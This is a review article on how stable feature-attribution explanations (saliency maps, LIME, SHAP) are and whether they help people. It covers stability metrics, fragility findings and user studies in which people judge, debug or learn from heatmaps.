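# Attribution stability and the usefulness of explanations to people

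## How stability and usefulness are measured

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Neural networks and other modern models combine their inputs through so many steps that nobody can tell the reasons for a decision by inspecting the model. A common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its contribution to the output. For images, software usually displays these scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

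Nobody knows the correct attribution scores in advance, so researchers evaluate attribution methods by properties that a computer can check. One of the most popular is stability, which many papers call robustness: how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is popular partly because measuring it takes little computation and no human participants, and partly because of an assumption that stable explanations serve people better. Testing that assumption requires measuring both the attribution and the person who reads it.

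### Six attribution methods

The simplest method takes the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for a class changes as each feature changes while the others stay fixed. Plain gradients fail where the model's output has levelled off, because even a very important feature can have a gradient near zero there.

Integrated Gradients tackles this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the real one. If $F$ is the class score, $x$ the input and $b$ the baseline, feature $i$ receives

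$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to $F(x)-F(b)$, a property called completeness. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) note in *FRInGe* that a different baseline or path can still give a qualitatively different explanation.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network, where the image has been reduced to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells. It weights that layer's feature maps by their gradients, adds them and enlarges the sum to the size of the image, so its maps show soft blobs. Guided Backpropagation sends the gradient back through the network to the pixels, setting negative values to zero along the way. Its maps are crisp and tend to trace edges.

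LIME and SHAP don't need access to the model's internal workings. LIME makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, typically linear, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*). SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats features as players in a team and credits each with the average change in output when it joins the possible groups of other features. Exact Shapley values require too much computation for most models, so SHAP approximates them by assuming that features are independent and the model is roughly linear (Galinkin, 2022, *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*).

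### The fragility findings

Most of these methods can return very different scores for inputs that a person could not tell apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) gave an early demonstration in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They used LIME and SHAP to explain neighbouring points in a toy dataset with two features. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a small neural network. The researchers then added a little random noise to the inputs of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The noise barely changed the predicted probability but did change the maps, LIME's dramatically. Finally, they searched for the image close to a photograph of a bull mastiff whose gradient map differed most from the photograph's. The image they found looks the same as the original, and the classifier gave it the same label with probability 0.7307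 instead of 0.7308, but the two maps have little in common.

That last result comes from a deliberate search for the worst neighbour, but random changes can also alter attribution maps substantially. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested both in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, published at the AAAI conference in 2019. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Attacks designed to alter the maps changed them far more. Neither kind of change altered the label.

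Ghorbani and colleagues give a geometrical explanation. A deep network divides its input space into many nearly flat pieces, and a small change to an image can move it into a piece where the gradient points in a different direction. On this account, the saliency method reports the local gradient correctly at both points, and the fragility belongs to the network. Their appendix also reports that random noise reshuffled the scores within small areas but left the overall shape of the maps mostly unchanged. This matters for human readers because two heatmaps can share less than a third of their top pixels and still look alike at a glance.

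Attributions are still unstable with newer methods and networks. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) ran four attribution methods on four image networks and about 70,000 images, and altered each image by rotation, sideways shift, brightening, noise or compression. They kept only the pairs of original and altered images for which the predicted class stayed the same. On ImageNet, the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring positions before and after the change was 0.06 for Integrated Gradients (about 11 shared positions) and 0.31 for Grad-CAM, where 1 means identical sets.

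These figures probably overstate the instability somewhat. A 15-degree rotation is not a tiny change, and the benchmark compares maps position by position without rotating them back, so even a map that followed the object exactly would score lower. The top 100 positions also make up less than a tenth of one percent of the map. On the two other image collections, fewer than 1% of the shifted, brightened or compressed pairs kept their predicted class, so the scores there come mostly from rotation and noise. Still, the model keeps its decision while its explanation changes this much, which is the phenomenon the earlier papers described. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) adds support for the view that the cause lies in the network. On a scale where 0 means no change in the direction of the attribution and 2 means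 a complete reversal, worst-case sensitivity averaged 0.61 for an ordinarily trained ResNet50, a widely used image network, and 0.10 for the same architecture trained with a higher learning rate.

### Measures of stability

For the formulas, let $e(x)$ be the list of attribution scores for input $x$, let $x'$ be a neighbour of $x$, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the ordinary length of a list of numbers (square the entries, add them, take the root). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

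$$L(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The neighbourhood $N(x)$ can be a small ball around $x$, which a computer has to search. When features are categories and tiny changes make no sense, it can be the set of real test cases near $x$. A low value means a stable explanation, but no particular value counts as good. The two researchers used it only to compare methods.

Sensitivity drops the denominator. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change anywhere within a radius $r$:

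$$S_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x')-e(x)\|.$$

It can never exceed $r$ times the Lipschitz value over the same ball, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. In the version of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*,

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x)=\int_{N_r(x)} D\big(e(x),e(z)\big)\,P_x(z)\,dz,$$

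where $D$ is any distance between explanations, $P_x$ says how likely each neighbour $z$ is, and the neighbourhood contains only points on which the model gives the same output. In practice researchers draw a handful of random neighbours and average; Pereira and colleagues used 20 per case. The average describes typical behaviour and the maximum the worst case, and an attribution can do well on the first while a single neighbour ruins the second.

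People tend to look at the few strongest features, so another family of measures asks only whether those survive. Top-$k$ overlap takes the $k$ highest-scoring features before and after the change. Ghorbani and colleagues report the share that the two sets have in common. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use the Jaccard form, which divides by the number of distinct features in the two sets together:

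$$J_k=\frac{|\text{top}_k(e(x))\cap \text{top}_k(e(x'))|}{|\text{top}_k(e(x))\cup \text{top}_k(e(x'))|}.$$

For images there is also the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers originally built to compare pictures. It slides a small window over the two maps, $A$ and $B$, and computes in each position

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)},$$

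where $\mu$ is the mean score inside the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps. SSIM rewards maps with the same layout even if the exact peaks differ, and it can therefore disagree sharply with top-$k$ overlap. The Integrated Gradients maps that scored 0.06 on overlap in the 2026 benchmark scored 0.71 on SSIM. Whether those maps are stable depends on whether their reader attends to the general layout or to the brightest points.

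Everything so far concerns input-side stability: it compares attributions before and after a small change in the input and leaves the model's own reaction out of the calculation. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that a model can reach the same label for two neighbours by different internal routes, in which case the explanation ought to change. They proposed three relative measures with a common numerator, the percentage change in the attribution. Relative Input Stability divides it by the percentage change in the input:

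$$\text{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon\right)}.$$

The inner divisions run feature by feature, the neighbours $x'$ must receive the same predicted class as $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the denominator above zero. Relative Representation Stability puts the percentage change in the network's hidden activations, $h$, in the denominator:

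$$\text{RRS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\left\|\dfrac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)}\right\|,\ \epsilon\right)}.$$

Relative Output Stability (ROS) uses the change in the model's logits, the raw class scores $F$ before the model converts them to probabilities:

$$\text{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\|F(x)-F(x')\|,\ \epsilon\right)}.$$

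All three scores measure instability, despite the word "stability" in their names, so lower is better. ROS is the usual score for output-side stability, and unlike RRS it does not require access to the network's hidden layers.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores loan applications on three features, each scaled between 0 and 1. Two applicants are almost identical, and the model approves both. Its logit for approval is 1.1 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

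| Feature | Applicant A | Applicant B | Attribution for A | Attribution for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Savings | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Years in job | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose B is A's only neighbour, so there is nothing to maximise over in the local Lipschitz estimate. The attributions differ by 0.3, −0.4 and 0, which gives a length of $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. The inputs differ by 0, −0.03 and −0.04, which gives a length of $\sqrt{0.0009+0.0016}=0.05$. The estimate is $0.5/0.05=10$, meaning the attributions differ by ten times as much as the inputs.

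To compute ROS, we first divide each change in attribution by A's original score for that feature. The relative changes are $0.3/0.6=0.5$ for income, $-0.4/0.4=-1$ for savings and 0 for years in job, and the length of this vector is $\sqrt{0.25+1}\approx1.12$. Dividing by the change in the logit, 0.1, gives an ROS of about 11.2.

If the logit had moved by 0.5 while the attributions stayed as they are in the table, ROS would fall to about 2.2, because a larger shift in the model's output would partly justify a larger shift in the explanation. The Lipschitz estimate would remain 10. Top-$k$ overlap depends heavily on $k$ in this example. The most important feature switches from income to savings, so top-1 overlap is 0, but the top two features are the same pair, so top-2 overlap is 1. The applicant and the neighbour would therefore hear different main reasons, but if each were given two reasons,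 they would hear the same two in a different order.

### Measures of usefulness

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) draws on a survey by Mohseni and Zarei that sorted evaluations of explainable AI into five families. Stability falls under computational measures, which don't involve people. The other four families need human participants and cover their mental models of the system, their satisfaction, their trust and reliance, and how well the human and AI perform a task together. Measures in these four families can also be divided into subjective ones, which record what people say about an explanation, and objective ones, which record what people can do with it.

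Subjective measures are mostly questionnaires. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale with eight items, each answered on a five-point scale, including "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." It also used the Trust in Automation Scale, which has six items for trust and five for distrust. Other researchers ask a single question, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?", an example listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025).

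Ratings are good evidence of how people perceived an explanation, and may predict whether people will read explanations at all, but they are poor evidence that anyone learned something true. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed similar plates of food, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but were better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar plates.

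A later experiment found the same gap more starkly. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security pensions. After each practice problem, one group read explanations with real content, another read "placebic" explanations that sounded like reasons but added no information, and a third read none. In a subsequent test, the group with real explanations made smaller errors than the placebic group and earned larger bonuses than either of the others. It also made smaller errors than the group with no explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. People rated the placebic explanations as highly for satisfaction as the real ones. The experiment used text explanations and did not test heatmaps, but it shows that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish explanations with content from those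 without.

Trust needs more careful interpretation than satisfaction, because someone who trusts a bad model is worse off than someone who doubts it. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias. A trust questionnaire can distinguish deserved from undeserved trust only if the researchers also vary how good the model is. Reliance, meaning how often people follow the model's advice, at least measures trust by what people do, and comparing reliance on right and wrong advice shows whether that trust is well placed.

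Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a given case, is the most direct objective test of understanding. If explanations have taught people how the model works, their predictions should improve. But the task forces people to study the AI, which they may barely look at in ordinary work. Buçinca and colleagues also ran their meal study in this form, with 183 participants who predicted the AI's answers instead of giving their own. The preference reversed, and people trusted and liked the similar plates more. Results from forward simulation may therefore not carry over to decisions that people make for themselves.

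In other objective tests, people try to find the model's errors, estimate its accuracy, or make real decisions with its help. Decision tasks come closest to the purpose of an explanation, but their results are the hardest to interpret because they also depend on the model's accuracy and the person's skill. For example, an excellent explanation could make no measurable difference because the participants already knew the answers.

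### Why stability might help people

The argument for linking stability to usefulness starts with what people expect of reasons. Galinkin holds that people expect the important factors to be similar for similar cases. If a bank turned down two applicants with nearly identical records and cited low income to one and low savings to the other, both would suspect that neither reason was the real one. Bhatt and colleagues draw a related standard from the philosophy of science, that a good explanation varies in proportion to changes in what it explains. By that standard, if a model's output has not changed, its explanation should not change much either.

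Stability also matters because a person who reads an explanation for one case usually wants to use it on the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that an explanation can stand in for the model around a given input only if it stays roughly constant there. *ExSum* (2022) argues that erratic explanations make it harder for human readers to find patterns that generalise, so stability is part of what makes a model understandable, though it can conflict with correctness. In the loan example, someone who had read only the explanation for A would wrongly expect income to dominate the explanation for B as well.

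These arguments are plausible, but they support three different claims, and papers on stability often slide from one to another.

One hypothesis is that people prefer stable explanations. Yeh and colleagues come close to this view when they treat low sensitivity as a form of simplicity. But stability is a relation between two attributions, so a person who sees only one attribution map cannot perceive it. If more stable methods get better ratings for single maps, the reason must be a visible feature that accompanies stability, such as less speckle.

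Another argument for stability is that people trust stable explanations more. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician who looks at two visually indistinguishable pathology images, both classified as malignant, and finds that the explanation highlights a different region in each. They call this highly disconcerting, and it surely would be. But a clinician who sees one map per patient, and never sees a near-duplicate, wouldn't notice the instability and so wouldn't lose trust because of it. Even where stability does raise trust, that helps only if the model deserves the trust.

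The remaining claim, that stable explanations help people understand a model better, is the most valuable and the most demanding. For it to hold, readers must notice a pattern across a series of cases and apply it to new ones, and that pattern must be true of the model. Neither Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola nor Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with people. Ratings of satisfaction or trust could not show whether the claim is true, because people in the Social Security experiment were just as satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing. Testing it requires a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting what the model will do with an applicant whose case has not yet been explained.

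## What people gain from saliency maps, and whether better scores mean more gain

The stability of saliency maps can matter to people's performance only if the maps affect it. If people judged 72% of cases correctly without a map and 73% with one, there would be very little gain for even a perfect measure of map quality to predict. But the average gain could also be small because good maps help and bad maps harm, so we need to find out both how much people gain from saliency maps and whether they gain more from maps that score better.

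### Mixed results across 68 user studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies published from 2016 to 2024 on saliency maps for image classification and closely related tasks. It covers only what people could do with the maps and leaves out ratings of trust or satisfaction.

In 47 of the studies, researchers compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because many studies had different results in different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, and the quality of the evidence is uneven. Müller set no minimum sample size, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance.

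The results are clearer when separated by task. People often did better with saliency maps on tasks about the model, such as predicting its output or, most consistently, spotting a bias. For example, maps made people more likely to notice that a model relied on an irrelevant artefact in the images. Maps also helped people learn how a model told two similar kinds of leaf apart, but not why it kept confusing two similar species of fox.

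The maps rarely helped people with tasks about the image itself. They did not make people better at recognising everyday objects or guessing someone's age from a photograph, and they usually did not help doctors classify medical images. The few studies that found gains in ordinary classification compared the maps with random guessing or randomly chosen image areas, which are easy to beat. Maps did help people learn to distinguish similar categories when used as feedback during training.

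Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows where the model's evidence is in an image, but not what that evidence is. This is useful when people don't know where to look. Someone guessing a person's age already knows to look at the face, and a heatmap over the wrinkles doesn't show what age they indicate.

People's ratings often didn't match their performance. Müller cites studies in which saliency maps raised people's trust in a model without improving the decisions they made with it. One likely reason is that people take a map that highlights a sensible part of the image as a sign that the model is right, so they agree with the model more often, even when it is wrong. But in one study of a system that answered questions about images, people did better with maps they rated highly and worse with maps they rated poorly.

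The review also covers several studies in which researchers deliberately made the maps worse, for instance by making them highlight irrelevant areas. This usually made little difference to how well people performed. In one experiment, people guessed ages equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another, well-placed maps made people agree with the model whether or not it was right.

Map quality may still matter in some tasks despite these results. A bad map can do little damage when the map is irrelevant to the task. Müller points to a later experiment with simulated explanations in which people inspected images for faults. They needed to know where to look, and misplaced highlights made them perform worse than with no explanation. If stability affects performance at all, the effect should be easiest to find in tasks of this kind.

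### Quality testers and faulty dog classifiers

Saliency maps seem well suited to checking a model before release. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, over 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's label and an attribution map for each, and rated whether the model was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

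The testers judged a normal model and four faulty set-ups. One model was trained on randomly assigned labels, and another had its final layer reset to random values. A third was trained on photographs in which each breed always appeared against its own background, such as pugs on a highway, so it could identify breeds by background alone. In the last set-up, a normal model was given breeds that were not in its training data.

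The maps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps for many noisy copies of an image.

The testers firmly rejected the models that gave wrong labels, but mostly because of the labels. The model trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, depending on the type of map. Anyone who can tell the dog breeds apart can see, even without a map, that such a model is broken.

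The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its labels would mostly have looked right and the maps were the main clue to the fault. Most testers noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but they were less decisive than they had been about wrong labels, and some still recommended the model.

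Testers' ratings depended on the type of map. With plain gradients, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the normal model to 2.35 for the faulty one, which relied on backgrounds. With SmoothGrad, it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, testers gave the normal model 2.81 and the faulty one 3.05, so the maps did not help them tell the two apart.

This experiment gives no support to the idea that steadier maps make for better testers, though the evidence is weak because the researchers did not measure stability. Testers did much better with plain gradients than with Integrated Gradients. Instability does not easily explain that difference, because Ghorbani and colleagues had found plain gradients fragile, and Integrated Gradients did badly in the 2026 benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar. Adebayo and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which they chose partly because earlier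 work had found it hard to manipulate. It did not differ significantly from plain gradients in any of the five set-ups.

In separate tests without participants, the same researchers found that some maps hardly changed when the model had faults. When they reset the higher layers of an image network to random values, the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, so a tester could not discover that fault from those maps, however stable they looked.

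Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs. Testers might pay more attention to the maps if they didn't know the field.

### Accepting or rejecting a model's label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. They recruited 320 members of the public and showed each of them 30 scored images, along with the model's label and confidence for each image. Participants decided whether each label was right. Some also saw an attribution map made with either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label.

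Two other groups served as comparisons. One saw a heatmap from separate software that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. The other saw the three most similar training images from the class the model had predicted.

About half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged dog breeds. A third of the images in each set had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier.

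| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM added 0.2 percentage points, while individual participants typically differed from their group's average by about 8 points. The effects of the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though one kind contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people with Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people with no explanation.

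The heatmaps look more helpful if the adversarial images are left out and the others are weighted by how often they occur in practice. On ImageNet, the model alone then reached 80.8%, people with only its confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%. But people shown the map of the most eye-catching object also did clearly better than the model alone, so a highlight may help simply by directing attention to the main object. On dog breeds, the groups with heatmaps still did worse than the model alone.

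Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people were more accurate on images whose maps scored higher. They used three common scores that compare the highlighted area with a hand-drawn box around the object, including intersection over union, which is the Jaccard measure applied to areas. The strongest correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, which would account for about 5% of the variation between images. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

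These scores measure location, not stability, so the weak correlations don't show whether stability scores would do better. Nguyen and colleagues had also planned to include plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. If noisy maps are also less stable, as they may well be, the main experiment compared only the more stable methods and had little chance of showing how much harm the least stable maps do.

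### Newer studies and the importance of location

The strongest evidence for heatmaps comes from tasks in which people look for something small. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment with factory workers at Siemens, who inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and another with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap.

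The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless cases. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. Both gains were statistically significant, and neither group took longer to decide.

Heatmaps seem to have helped in different ways in the two experiments. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without, and they also followed more of its correct ones. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more correct predictions, but they overruled slightly fewer wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). The radiologists gained mainly by agreeing more with an AI that was usually right, which could make them less accurate with a worse model.

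These results fit Müller's explanation. A worker who sees a highlighted solder joint can inspect it and decide whether it is defective, so knowing the location solves most of the problem.

Heatmaps helped people much less with abstract puzzles in the experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text written by a language model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

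The second experiment split 100 people into five groups. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Neither heatmaps nor any other addition gave a significant improvement over the AI's answer alone, though with only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Some explanations do seem to help. In a third experiment, on verbal logic questions, written explanations from a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%.

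There is still little evidence from experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see and adjust the concepts a model had recognised reached 75% accuracy, and those who also had saliency maps reached 81.7%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09 in a one-sided test for improvement).

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, from a search that ran to November 2025. They found that attribution maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but the effect on their decisions was less clear. They also call the research methodologically fragile. The newer work therefore strengthens the case for heatmaps in tasks where people must find something, but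 it has not overturned Müller's broader conclusion.

### An experiment that varied only correctness

None of these experiments can show which property of a map helps people. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differ in how accurately they reflect the model, how much they highlight, and whether their maps look like blobs or speckle. If people do better with one, any of these differences could be the reason. The comparisons of real methods by Colin and colleagues in 2022 and Kares and colleagues in 2025 have the same problem.

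Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making artificial explanations. They varied the explanations' correctness, also called faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used.

The study used wiggly lines, each 200 time points long, made by adding up small random steps. Each line had either a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, inserted at a random position. A simulated AI assigned lines with an inserted peak to Class A and lines with an inserted valley to Class B. The random steps also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so a person could not easily tell which one determined the class.

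A heatmap over the line supplied the missing information. In the fully correct version, it highlighted the 30 points of the inserted feature. For the other versions, the researchers randomly moved the highlight left or right until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. At 70%, for example, it covered 21 of the feature's 30 points and 9 neighbouring points outside it. The researchers also added noise and smoothing to make all the heatmaps look like real attributions.

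Even a perfect heatmap showed people only where to look. They had to discover for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley meant the other.

Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one correctness level, with about 50 people per level. They predicted the AI's decision for 20 training lines and learned the right answer after each one. They then did the same for 20 test lines without feedback. This task is called forward simulation, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

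The design isolates the effect of correctness. The heatmaps had the same colours, smoothness and general appearance at every level of correctness, and differed only in where the highlight was. The researchers randomly assigned participants to levels, so the groups should not have differed systematically. Participants could not rely on what they knew about dogs or faces. And because the researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

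Average accuracy on the test lines was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Baer and colleagues made five comparisons between these levels. For each, they tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct heatmaps and whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20) or more.

| Correctness levels compared | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
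|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% and 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful drop |
| 55% and 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful drop |
| 70% and 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful drop |
| 55% and 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No meaningful difference |

The data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points, so the inconclusive result does not show that 85% is as good as 100%. This matters to developers of attribution methods because real methods could plausibly differ by this much.

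Baer and colleagues suggest that below some threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, further errors make little difference. That may be right, but the result at the bottom of the scale is limited evidence for it. At 70% correctness, people were already only about four points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall further. An easier task might have shown a steady decline.

Participants' scores also varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others scored near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

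When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 14 people named the peaks and valleys when the heatmaps were 100% correct and 17 when they were 85% correct, but only 4 at 70% and 2 at 55%. Some people could predict the AI without being able to explain it. Among the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 11 named the wrong pattern or none. Even a fully correct explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to read it, and across all four groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap and never mentioned the line underneath.

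People were poor judges of how much they had learned. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the group as a whole did little better than guessing. People's ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but most of the correlations were close to zero at lower levels of correctness.

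The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the 70% and 55% versions misled people or were merely useless. The rule was also simple, and real attribution methods may make errors other than shifting the highlight.

Baer and colleagues varied correctness, not stability. Correctness is how well an explanation matches the model, while stability is how well it matches the explanation for a slightly different input. A heatmap that always sat nine points to the right of the true feature would be only 70% correct but could be perfectly stable. The feedback in training might even have taught people to allow for the error by looking slightly to the left.

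Participants could not learn such a correction in the actual experiment, because the highlight moved left or right at random. At 55% correctness, two heatmaps for the same line could be 27 points apart and share only 3 of their 30 highlighted points. So the less correct heatmaps were also more erratic, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But participants never saw two heatmaps for the same line side by side, so they could not directly notice the instability.

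Baer and colleagues suggest using the same approach to study robustness. A study could shift every highlight by nine points, always to the right for one group and in a random direction for another. Explanations would be 70% correct for both groups, so comparing the groups' accuracy would show whether people cope better with a stable error than with an erratic one.

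## When people see explanations change

Few studies have shown people changing explanations to see how they react, and those that did used quite different kinds of change. In one, the explanation changed after small edits to a case, which is the kind of change that stability scores measure. In others, the explanation changed because developers had updated the model, because it came from a second model, or because a chatbot had answered the same question twice.

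### Student grades and hand-edited charts

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* (2023), Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to predict secondary-school students' grades with help from a model's explanations. The model, a large collection of small decision trees, sorted students into six grades, from A+ to F, using ten facts about each, such as study time, absences and past failures. The explanations were LIME charts showing how much weight each fact carried.

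In the stability tasks, the researchers made two minor changes to a student's record, one after the other, and showed participants an updated chart each time. They edited the charts by hand so that the weights barely changed in the steady condition and changed a lot in the fluctuating condition. Participants then made a prediction for a new student record.

After each task, participants used a five-point scale to rate five statements about the explanation system, such as whether it was trustworthy and its results reliable. Their ratings did not differ significantly between steady and fluctuating charts, even though everyone had just watched the charts change. But with only 30 participants, a test of this kind would miss a drop in trust of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three. A large loss of trust is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

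The steady charts did perform better on the researchers' other measure, with a paired t-statistic of 3.842. Dividing this by the square root of the number of participants gives an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

This measure is the share of a participant's decisions that were appropriate. Wang and colleagues call it "behaviour-based trust" and conclude that people trust more robust explanations more, but a person can make appropriate decisions without trusting the explanation. Someone who distrusted a chart, ignored it and predicted the right grade from common sense would get a high score for trust. The score would also be low for a participant who trusted a misleading chart and followed it to the wrong grade.

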